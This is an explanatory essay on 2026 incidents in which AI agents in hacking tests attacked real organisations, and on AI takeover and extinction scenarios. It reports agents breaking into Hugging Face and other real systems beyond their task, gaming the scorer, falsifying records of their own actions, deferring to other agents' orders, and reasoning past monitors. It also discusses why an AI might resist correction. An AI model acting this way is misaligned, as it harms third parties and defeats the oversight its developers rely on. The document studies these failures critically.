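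The difficulty of the exercises gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and METR reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents had no safe way to give up, so some kept trying riskier things. The 198 unsolved exercises were 22% of the set but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board, which made an unsolved exercise nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of that difference is to be expected, because an agent that solves its exercise doesn't need to ask for help.

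OpenAI also trains models to work in teams, and it thinks the agents kept doing so in tests where each should have worked alone. They too readily treated one another's messages as orders. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems outside the test, but it dropped this objection after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

The number of agents probably mattered too. If, hypothetically, one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% among 300 agents and 95% among 30,000. Once the board exists, the other agents only have to find it.

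Finally, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. It also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

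OpenAI now requires such monitors whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent a repeat (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026), so this last change may prove the most important.

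### A better score, not power

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's scorer worked. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag and reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but it agrees that the attack gained the agents nothing. Its version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have just handed them in.

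Neither account describes a plan to gain lasting power or to avoid being switched off. Some agents risked failing their own exercises, or ended their own runs early, to collect information for the group. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". This behaviour is weak evidence against a drive to survive, because thousands of copies of the same model were running and it is unclear what any single copy would have been trying to preserve.

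The agents gathered power as a means to a better test score, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Some stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that the group might be able to use. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company at once, although nobody wanted any harm. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, by contrast, required a leader who wanted mass death and followers willing to help him.

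Some researchers object to calling this "rogue AI". *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computing professor, who said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. The training had indeed rewarded cheating, but an agent can respond to incentives and still be rogue. The instructions allowed only one way of completing each exercise, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

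A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left the board. Hundreds of others carried on, so the refusals did not stop the attack the way refusals stopped the 1991 coup in Moscow, where the plotters had nobody else to send.

This was not a loss of control by the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI still had a clear way to regain control. The model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so staff could have ended the agents' runs at any time, but for most of July they did not know they needed to.

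### What the investigators could not examine

Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to the message board and the records of about 1,300 agents. The agreed period for the investigation ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the activity in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

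Another excluded question was whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. This matters a great deal here because the incident shows only what agents did for a test score when breaking into a technology company seemed useful. It doesn't show whether they would have refrained from breaking into a hospital. OpenAI had locked away the model, so the researchers could not run it to find out.

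They also had to rely on AI for most of the reading, because many of the records were millions of words long. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. These AI reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR noticed no lies from them but could not rule lies out. The attackers had also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so in about 7% of the records METR examined. Every case it found was a small trial meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person, but more skilful tampering might have left no trace.

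OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It also admits that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate, because they come largely from the board itself, but the account of what the agents were trying to achieve is less certain.

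### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

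The Claude models did not have to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four attempts, it recognised that the company was real and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 got its code onto 15 real systems and used what it found there to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it realised that its target was real.

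Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and it was encouraged that its newest model had stopped. In September it took much of this back. It had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model usually attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model went on attacking in most replays, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task.

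This is a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI now relies on heavily. Anthropic found that its own monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Filters that block hacking requests would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Two of the model's successors still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 itself.

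Anthropic's cases were narrower than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent that pursued only its assigned task, and the company found no attempts to hide evidence. But the cases began six months before the attack on Hugging Face, although the public heard about that attack first. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases, with access to records from outside the periods in which they happened.

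### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Soon afterwards, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Amodei proposed a three-part plan and committed Anthropic to the first part whatever its competitors did.

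Amodei warned that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He was extrapolating from July, when agents that nobody was directing got out of a closed test, organised themselves and broke into another company. AI is improving at an accelerating rate, so a later swarm could have the same faults and far more skill.

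In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), security experts disagreed about whether AI agents could take over the internet. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would become reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify pointed out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, which no single attack would capture. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

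In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced action against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. That is only about one in 7,000 of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices.

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the question of cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap to run because the hijacked devices do the work. A swarm of AI agents needs a powerful model and the computers to run it. If a company provides the model, it can cut the swarm off; otherwise somebody has to pay for the computing. The price may not be much of an obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a hardened network cheaply in the British tests. The need for computers is a bigger problem, because a hijacked camera cannot run a frontier model. The agents would have to keep control of machines in data centres,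 where the owners are much more likely to notice.

The July attack was also short-lived. It faded once most of the agents' runs had ended, and Hugging Face shut out the rest two days after the break-in. A lasting swarm would have to run its model where the developer could not switch it off, either by copying the weights or by using an open-weight model. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in the three incidents it first disclosed, and OpenAI's summary mentions no such attempt by its agents.

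Other experts thought a swarm could do great harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. One faulty update from a security company caused disruption on that scale in 2024, when it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Engineers knew what had gone wrong, and nobody was working against them. Agents that kept breaking things while people tried to repair them would be much harder to deal with.

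A costly attack of this kind by 2027 is plausible, particularly as the British tests showed a large jump in skill after Amodei wrote. Control of the entire internet is implausible unless agents first learn to keep themselves running without their developers, which no published incident shows them doing. Even the damage he predicted would probably be less than 1% of a year's world output, a tiny fraction of what Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation. To threaten humanity's survival, software would need a way to act on the physical world, such as the one in "Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that builds nanotechnology".

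### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the American congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

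The bill would have done little about the incident that prompted it, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and did so once it understood what they were doing. A duty to monitor internal tests and pass on warnings like those of late May would have helped more. The bill may not cover such a case, since Tom's Hardware describes it as applying to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model, and to harm from models already in use, while the model behind the attack was an internal prototype.

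It would be more useful against a system that the public already uses, if the switch works. Semafor notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the means of shutting them down. A developer's switch also cannot shut down a stolen copy, or an open-weight model on somebody else's computers, where a persistent swarm would most likely run.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, and no later stage is on record. Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass the bill this year. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

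## Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that builds nanotechnology

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could act only on computers, and they ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for almost two decades that a far more intelligent AI would soon escape both limits. It would design molecular machines, get people to make the first ones, and use those to build its own industry, with no person directing either the AI or the nanotechnology.

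### Three versions of the argument

Yudkowsky (2008) set out this scenario in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book in which Phoenix and Treder warned about factory-made weapons. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, and a mind on much faster hardware might think a million times as fast as a person. It would then do as much thinking in a week as a person could in 19,000 years. Waiting for people to build things would seem very slow to such a mind, so it would seek "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale at its own pace. Molecular manufacturing qualifies because its basic operations are fast and atoms are precise parts in ready supply. Yudkowsky imagined an AI acquiring molecular manufacturing about a week after it learned to predict how proteins fold.

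Yudkowsky returned to the example in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He claimed more generally that a sufficiently intelligent AI with a moderately good connection to the outside world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. He now described nanotechnology as a "lower bound", the least that such an AI could manage, because people had already calculated that physics allows it. In his scenario, microscopic machines spread around the world unnoticed and then kill everyone "within the same second".

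Yudkowsky also mocked critics who had once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict protein folding. He was right about that, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did so in 2020. No nanofactory followed, which suggests that predicting the shapes of proteins was a small part of the work of building one. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool rather than the fast general mind of the 2008 chapter.

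The latest version is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its story of an AI takeover deliberately leaves out general-purpose molecular manufacturing. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement on the book's website, they say nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument, though they still expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful.

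The nanotechnology argument has roughly six premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI that is far better than people at science and engineering.
2. The AI has a goal that gives no weight to human welfare, and taking control would serve that goal.
3. It can work out the design of molecular machines mostly by thinking, with few experiments.
4. It can get laboratories or individuals to make the first parts, without their understanding what the parts are for.
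5. It can use those parts to build better tools, and repeat this until its machines can copy themselves and run without people.
6. People do not notice in time, or cannot stop it.

If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be 26%. At 95% each, it would be 74%. Yudkowsky would object that the AI does not have to follow this list. In 2008 he compared the AI to a hacker who combines several minor weaknesses to take over a computer and tries another path when one is blocked.

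### Hands, speed and secrecy

An AI needs people to run power stations and replace broken chips. If it killed them all too early, it would soon stop working. Machines that copy themselves and gather their own energy would remove that dependence. They would also let the AI act before rival AI systems caught up, and they could be too small to notice.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular objection, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", that people would have several chances to step in before an AI became unstoppable. Secrecy weakens this objection because those chances are of little use if the first visible sign is the final attack. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also concludes that engineers would have to get the AI's goals right on the first attempt that mattered. They normally learn from failure, but they can't learn from one that kills everybody.

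Like Drexler, Yudkowsky and Soares treat living cells as proof that such machines are possible. Their example in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement is algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Many strains double in less than a day. They regard this as a minimum because evolution can't plan ahead and has trouble with any improvement that requires several changes at once. If a useful mechanism needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. A human designer can include all five parts in the first model. Aircraft carry thousands of times as much as any bird, so they expect designed molecular machines to outperform cells by similarly wide margins.

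One answer in the forum discussion *Will nanotech biotech be what leads to AI doom* disputes this, arguing that cells are already close to the physical limits on energy efficiency and information density, so even a superintelligence could not design vastly more capable robots. On this view, the realistic form of nanotechnology would be advanced biotechnology. But a machine no more efficient than a cell might still be much stronger or harder to kill. The objection weakens the idea that molecular machines would give an AI enormous new computing power more than the idea that they would be dangerous.

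Yudkowsky thinks that even people with a safe AI would need comparable power, because they would have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is an AI that uses nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He says he does not recommend this and uses it only to indicate how much power they would need. But whoever directed such an AI could disarm every rival, the kind of concentrated power that Davidson and colleagues warned about in their work on coups.

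### Why an AI would want control

The AI in this scenario need not hate people to harm them. Its motive comes from instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

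Swoboda and colleagues explain how this could turn an ordinary mistake into a conflict. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. An AI may therefore end up with a goal its makers did not intend. It cannot achieve that goal if somebody switches it off, and is unlikely to if somebody gives it a different one, so it has a reason to resist when its makers try to correct the mistake. More resources and better reasoning would help it both to resist and to pursue the goal.

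An AI with a reason to resist humans would also need a high enough chance of success for rebellion to make sense. In a hypothetical example, an AI can achieve 60% of its goal by working within human rules, 100% by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. It should try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If its goal were so open-ended that it could achieve only 1% within human rules, a chance just over 1% would be enough. This is why critics have a point when they say that moderate power satisfies most goals, and why Yudkowsky concentrates on goals that can never be fully satisfied. Nanotechnology would make success more likely by allowing fast and secret production.

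Some critics expect a superintelligence to share human values. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that such a system "wouldn't care about our values, like killing all humans is not right". Yudkowsky replies that intelligence can serve nearly any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Even Caplan (2016), an economist whom Yudkowsky had challenged to say which premises he rejected, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". An AI can also understand a value without acting on it, as the Hugging Face agents did when they recognised their attack as unethical and continued. But the thesis is only that a brilliant AI could have a terrible goal, and evidence is needed to settle how often training would produce one.

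The argument also requires a system that keeps one goal for years and across many copies. The July agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and an agent that stops pursuing its goal when the task ends has no reason to build a worldwide industry. This objection may weaken as developers try to build agents that can work on longer projects, although those projects would also end.

### A physicist looks at the state of the field

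The best-known technical criticism is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023), which a computational physicist published under the pseudonym titotal in September 2023. Its title comes from Yudkowsky's name for the machines in his 2022 version of the scenario. That name did not appear in the scientific literature, so titotal looked at the nearest real research, the attempt by Freitas, Merkle and others in the Nanofactory Collaboration to build with diamond-like materials.

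The group had hoped to be assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all its listed publications were theoretical. One laboratory, run by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried the experiments. It spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurred images, and switched to silicon. One problem was that the microscope tip often loses its sharp end. Researchers working on silicon can restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

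Without clear images, nobody could tell whether a reaction on diamond had worked, so years of calculations about the best tool were of little practical use. According to titotal, theorists easily miss this kind of obstacle, and nobody outside the specialty could be expected to predict it.

The equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve exactly for systems of this size, so researchers use approximations, which can disagree. In one simulation, a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond failed four times out of five when it contained germanium and every time when it contained silicon. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium version succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. An AI with only these results would have needed an experiment to know which to trust.

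Experiments take time because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why attempts failed. Although an AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, it would still have to wait for parts to be delivered. titotal guessed that, at the 2023 pace of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. AI would help, but people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping anyone who tried to build one. Another forum essay, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, also argues that the work would need the best human-run laboratories.

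Some of this is out of date, because the CBN researchers have since placed carbon atoms on silicon reliably, though only after the kind of repeated testing that titotal described. The essay is weakest on the AI Yudkowsky has in mind. Its main analysis covers roughly the next decade and assumes no rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability, and titotal warned readers to treat the remarks about more advanced AI with extra caution.

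Readers also objected that the machines would need too much energy. One calculated that turning even 1% of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide into diamond machines would take thousands of years, even with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Another calculated that converting all of it would take about 30 years. Both assumed that the atmosphere holds about 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide (a mole is the chemist's unit for counting molecules), which is close to the amount of air in the whole atmosphere. The atmosphere actually holds about 7 × 10¹⁶ moles of carbon dioxide. At the readers' figure of 390 kilojoules per mole, converting all of it would take about 3 × 10²² joules, or three days of sunlight. With a thousandth of the sunlight, machines could convert 1% of the carbon dioxide in about a month, so a shortage of energy does not rule out the scenario.

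### How much testing can thinking replace?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast mind would sometimes have to wait for experiments. But in another supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that better thinking can shorten the wait. An AI might find the answer in old data, run many quick tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Their main example is Einstein's general relativity, which scientists confirmed with observations during the solar eclipse of 1919. They say careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Relativity is a favourable example, though, because it is one elegant theory about bodies moving through nearly empty space, whereas a factory designer has to deal with thousands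 of different parts and dirty surfaces.

Their other example, the Human Genome Project, shows how researchers can remove delays. It took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a saving of only about 13%. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using improved methods. An AI could presumably save much more time, since it could start with the better methods or invent them sooner.

If an AI did all the thinking instantly, titotal's 60 years would shrink to the time spent waiting for physical results. If that waiting makes up 10% of the total and nothing can shorten it, the project still takes six years. If it makes up 1%, the project takes about seven months. The true share could be small, because very few people have worked on the problem and much of the 60 years may be due to neglect. But to finish in the week that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, the waiting would have to be about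 0.03% of the total. A project of seven months or even six years could still be dangerous, but it would give people time to notice.

One reader of titotal's essay imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers, with perfect memories, who could think for a billion years but could run no interesting experiments and only limited computer simulations. The reader guessed that they would have about a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. This thought experiment shows why people who agree about what today's laboratories can do can disagree about what a superintelligence could do. The reader also thought the answer mattered little, because weaker AI systems would already have made people obsolete by the time one existed.

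### Whether the example matters

Defenders of Yudkowsky often say that nanotechnology is only an example. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. On this view, titotal refuted one way an AI might defeat humanity, but not the forecast that it would.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* argued about this at length. One described a woman who says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are safe, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter's point was that she may be right, but her listeners should trust the forecast a little less. Another commenter answered that the real prediction was sabotage and that exploding boilers were just one possible method. He joked that his estimate was 56.4% both before and after reading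 the engineer's report.

Both readers can be right, depending on how good the other methods are. Suppose nanotechnology would give an AI a 30% chance of taking over, and all other methods together would give it an independent 50% chance. The total chance is then 65%, and it falls to 50% if nanotechnology proves impossible. If the other methods had a 95% chance, the total would fall only from 96.5% to 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently believe something like the second case. To persuade others, they need evidence for the other methods that does not rest on the claim that a superintelligence would find a way.

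Without such evidence the forecast is hard to test, since a defender can replace every refuted method with an unknown one. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In 2008 Yudkowsky had given a more modest reason for imagining an AI with almost magical powers. He called it a conservative assumption for engineers, because a design that would be harmful in an all-powerful AI is a bad design anyway. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it doesn't help estimate how likely such powers are.

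### Robots instead of nanomachines

A forum essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, offers an alternative scenario for readers who doubt both superintelligence and molecular manufacturing. An AI first gains power in one country by manipulating people and ruling through human puppets. It then has robots build more robots until they can run an economy without people. It attacks the rest of the world only after that, using weapons that already exist or that people could make.

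This route needs no new physics, but it takes longer and is easier to see. The essay guesses that the robots would take about a year to build and names chip factories as the main difficulty. The robot industry would have to grow to about the size of the present world economy, and other countries could bomb its power stations and data centres while it grew. Starting from a thousandth of that size, it would take ten months if it doubled every month, or ten years if it doubled every year, in which case nobody could overlook it.

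However, the AI may not have to hide. Companies would buy robots that ran factories more cheaply than people could, and governments would welcome the growth. An AI with a hidden aim could wait while its owners built the infrastructure for it. People would see every robot but have no warning, because each purchase would look like good business. Seeing the robots would protect people only if someone were willing to refuse a profitable machine.

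AI could therefore cause human extinction without nanotechnology, provided it can eventually support itself in some other way. But the scenario in which everyone dies suddenly, with no sign of preparation, does depend on nanotechnology, which one of titotal's readers called "load bearing" for that story. If molecular manufacturing is impossible or takes decades, an AI must either fight while people can still respond or persuade them to give it control gradually. Gradual control resembles the case of the dictator who replaces his officials with software and discovers too late that it has aims of its own.

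### What 2026 has changed

AI's progress in 2026 has greatly strengthened the premise that somebody will build an AI far better than people at science. In October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. This makes it harder to argue that machines only recombine what people already know, which was a reasonable position ten years ago. Sceptics now have to explain why a system that can settle a central problem of analysis would be unable to master molecular design.

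Mathematics needs no laboratory, though, and a computer can check a proof within a day. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is more relevant to nanotechnology because it tests how well AI chooses experiments. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by human experts on eight AI research tasks. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a better thinker needs fewer tests. But those experiments ran on computers and required no physical work such as growing crystals or cleaning vacuum chambers, and a factor of 2.3 is far less than an AI would need to build a nanofactory in a week.

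The Hugging Face attack made it more believable that AI agents would pursue a goal by means their operators had forbidden, but it provided no evidence that the agents had a lasting wish for control. No AI has secretly got people to build a machine that could make better machines, and none controls an industry that could keep running without human workers.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it does all AI research, but says almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would then be to build.

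Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying the exact number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need to build it. It knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. Nobody has done the same for a nanofactory. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build one within a few years, smarter ones could too, even if nobody can predict how they would think. If the billion could not, the argument would depend on what greater intelligence could add and which experiments it could make unnecessary.

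## RAND's study and expert surveys on extinction

Yudkowsky's scenario ends with everybody dead, but it depends on machines that nobody can yet build. In May 2025 the research institute RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone by more familiar means. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. He explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they doubted AI could do this, so they tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

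The team considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three dangers commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change) and worked out what an attacker would have to do in each case and what obstacles they would face.

### Bombs, diseases and greenhouse gases

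Nine countries own just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if AI launched all of them, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team also considered how AI might start such a war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make them, or AI could get into the control systems without permission. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND judged that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that the situation could change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access.

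The conclusion that some people would survive is stronger, but it assumes arsenals of today's size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a catastrophic nuclear winter would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. RAND's most reassuring result might therefore no longer hold after a nuclear build-up of the size Gubrud thought possible.

RAND was less sure about disease, and its report leaves open whether an engineered pandemic is a likely extinction risk. Vermeer's article goes further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because a deliberately made outbreak might kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI system would have to find and kill the people in them, using robots or human helpers, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were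 probably failing for lack of staff.

The team did not think ordinary global warming could cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" that might refute the team's hypothesis. The report adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

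Production would also be hard to hide, because someone would have to explain the purpose of so much gas. Making 300 million tonnes over ten years would mean producing 30 million tonnes a year, about a sixth of the mass of ammonia that the world makes annually.

An attacker might combine several methods. RAND recognised that a disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving towns, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes an 18-month project that reached the related view that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing dangers. Judging each danger separately, as RAND mostly did, probably makes extinction look somewhat harder to cause than it would be.

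### The last 820,000 people

If a disease killed 99.99% of a world population of 8.2 billion, 820,000 people would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity, and the last survivors would be the hardest to reach.

If 1,000 communities of 500 people each cut themselves off, and an attacker had a 99% chance of wiping out any one of them, independently of the others, the chance of wiping out all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. On average, ten communities would survive, with 5,000 people between them, though they might be too scattered to find one another. To have an even chance of killing everyone, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.93% per community.

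*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments behind opposing views of AI risk, includes an optimist's version of this point. The optimist expects superintelligent AI to arrive before AI can maintain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working while some people survived. An AI system might still attack, through recklessness or a mistaken belief that it could manage alone. Such an attack might kill most people alive today, though humanity would survive.

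### Four capabilities to watch for

RAND identified four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, so each is a useful warning sign. Developers have already seen AI systems deceive people, and some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions. In the British tests, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened company network, which is still far short of running a chemical industry. No AI system can yet maintain itself without people, and the robots needed for that should be fairly easy to notice in advance.

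Given the three routes, it is also worth monitoring any role for AI in nuclear launch decisions, unexplained production of powerful greenhouse gases, and outbreaks of unfamiliar diseases. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on those gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. All of these would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about the benefits. That is a value judgement, and the study gives it little support because it did not estimate the benefits or the probability of extinction.

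Someone who passed Torres's button test, and wanted everyone dead, might use AI that had no such aim. This person would face the same problem as an AI pursuing extinction itself, because reaching the last communities takes organisation, which would disappear as people died. Unless machines could finish the work alone, even a well-equipped successor to Aum Shinrikyo would be far more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

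RAND also concluded that none of its three scenarios could end in extinction by accident. This finding is limited to those scenarios and doesn't cover Yudkowsky's main fear, that an AI system with some other goal would kill everyone as a side effect.

### Molecular manufacturing, conquest and tyranny

Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only as something that other people fear. If his team had included molecular manufacturing, two of the obstacles would have looked smaller. Nanofactories could help an AI system maintain itself, and grey goo might reach communities that had isolated themselves from a disease, within the heat limits described in "Freitas's calculation of how fast replicators could spread". The omission is reasonable in a study meant to inform current policy, but because of it, RAND's findings cannot settle the argument with Yudkowsky.

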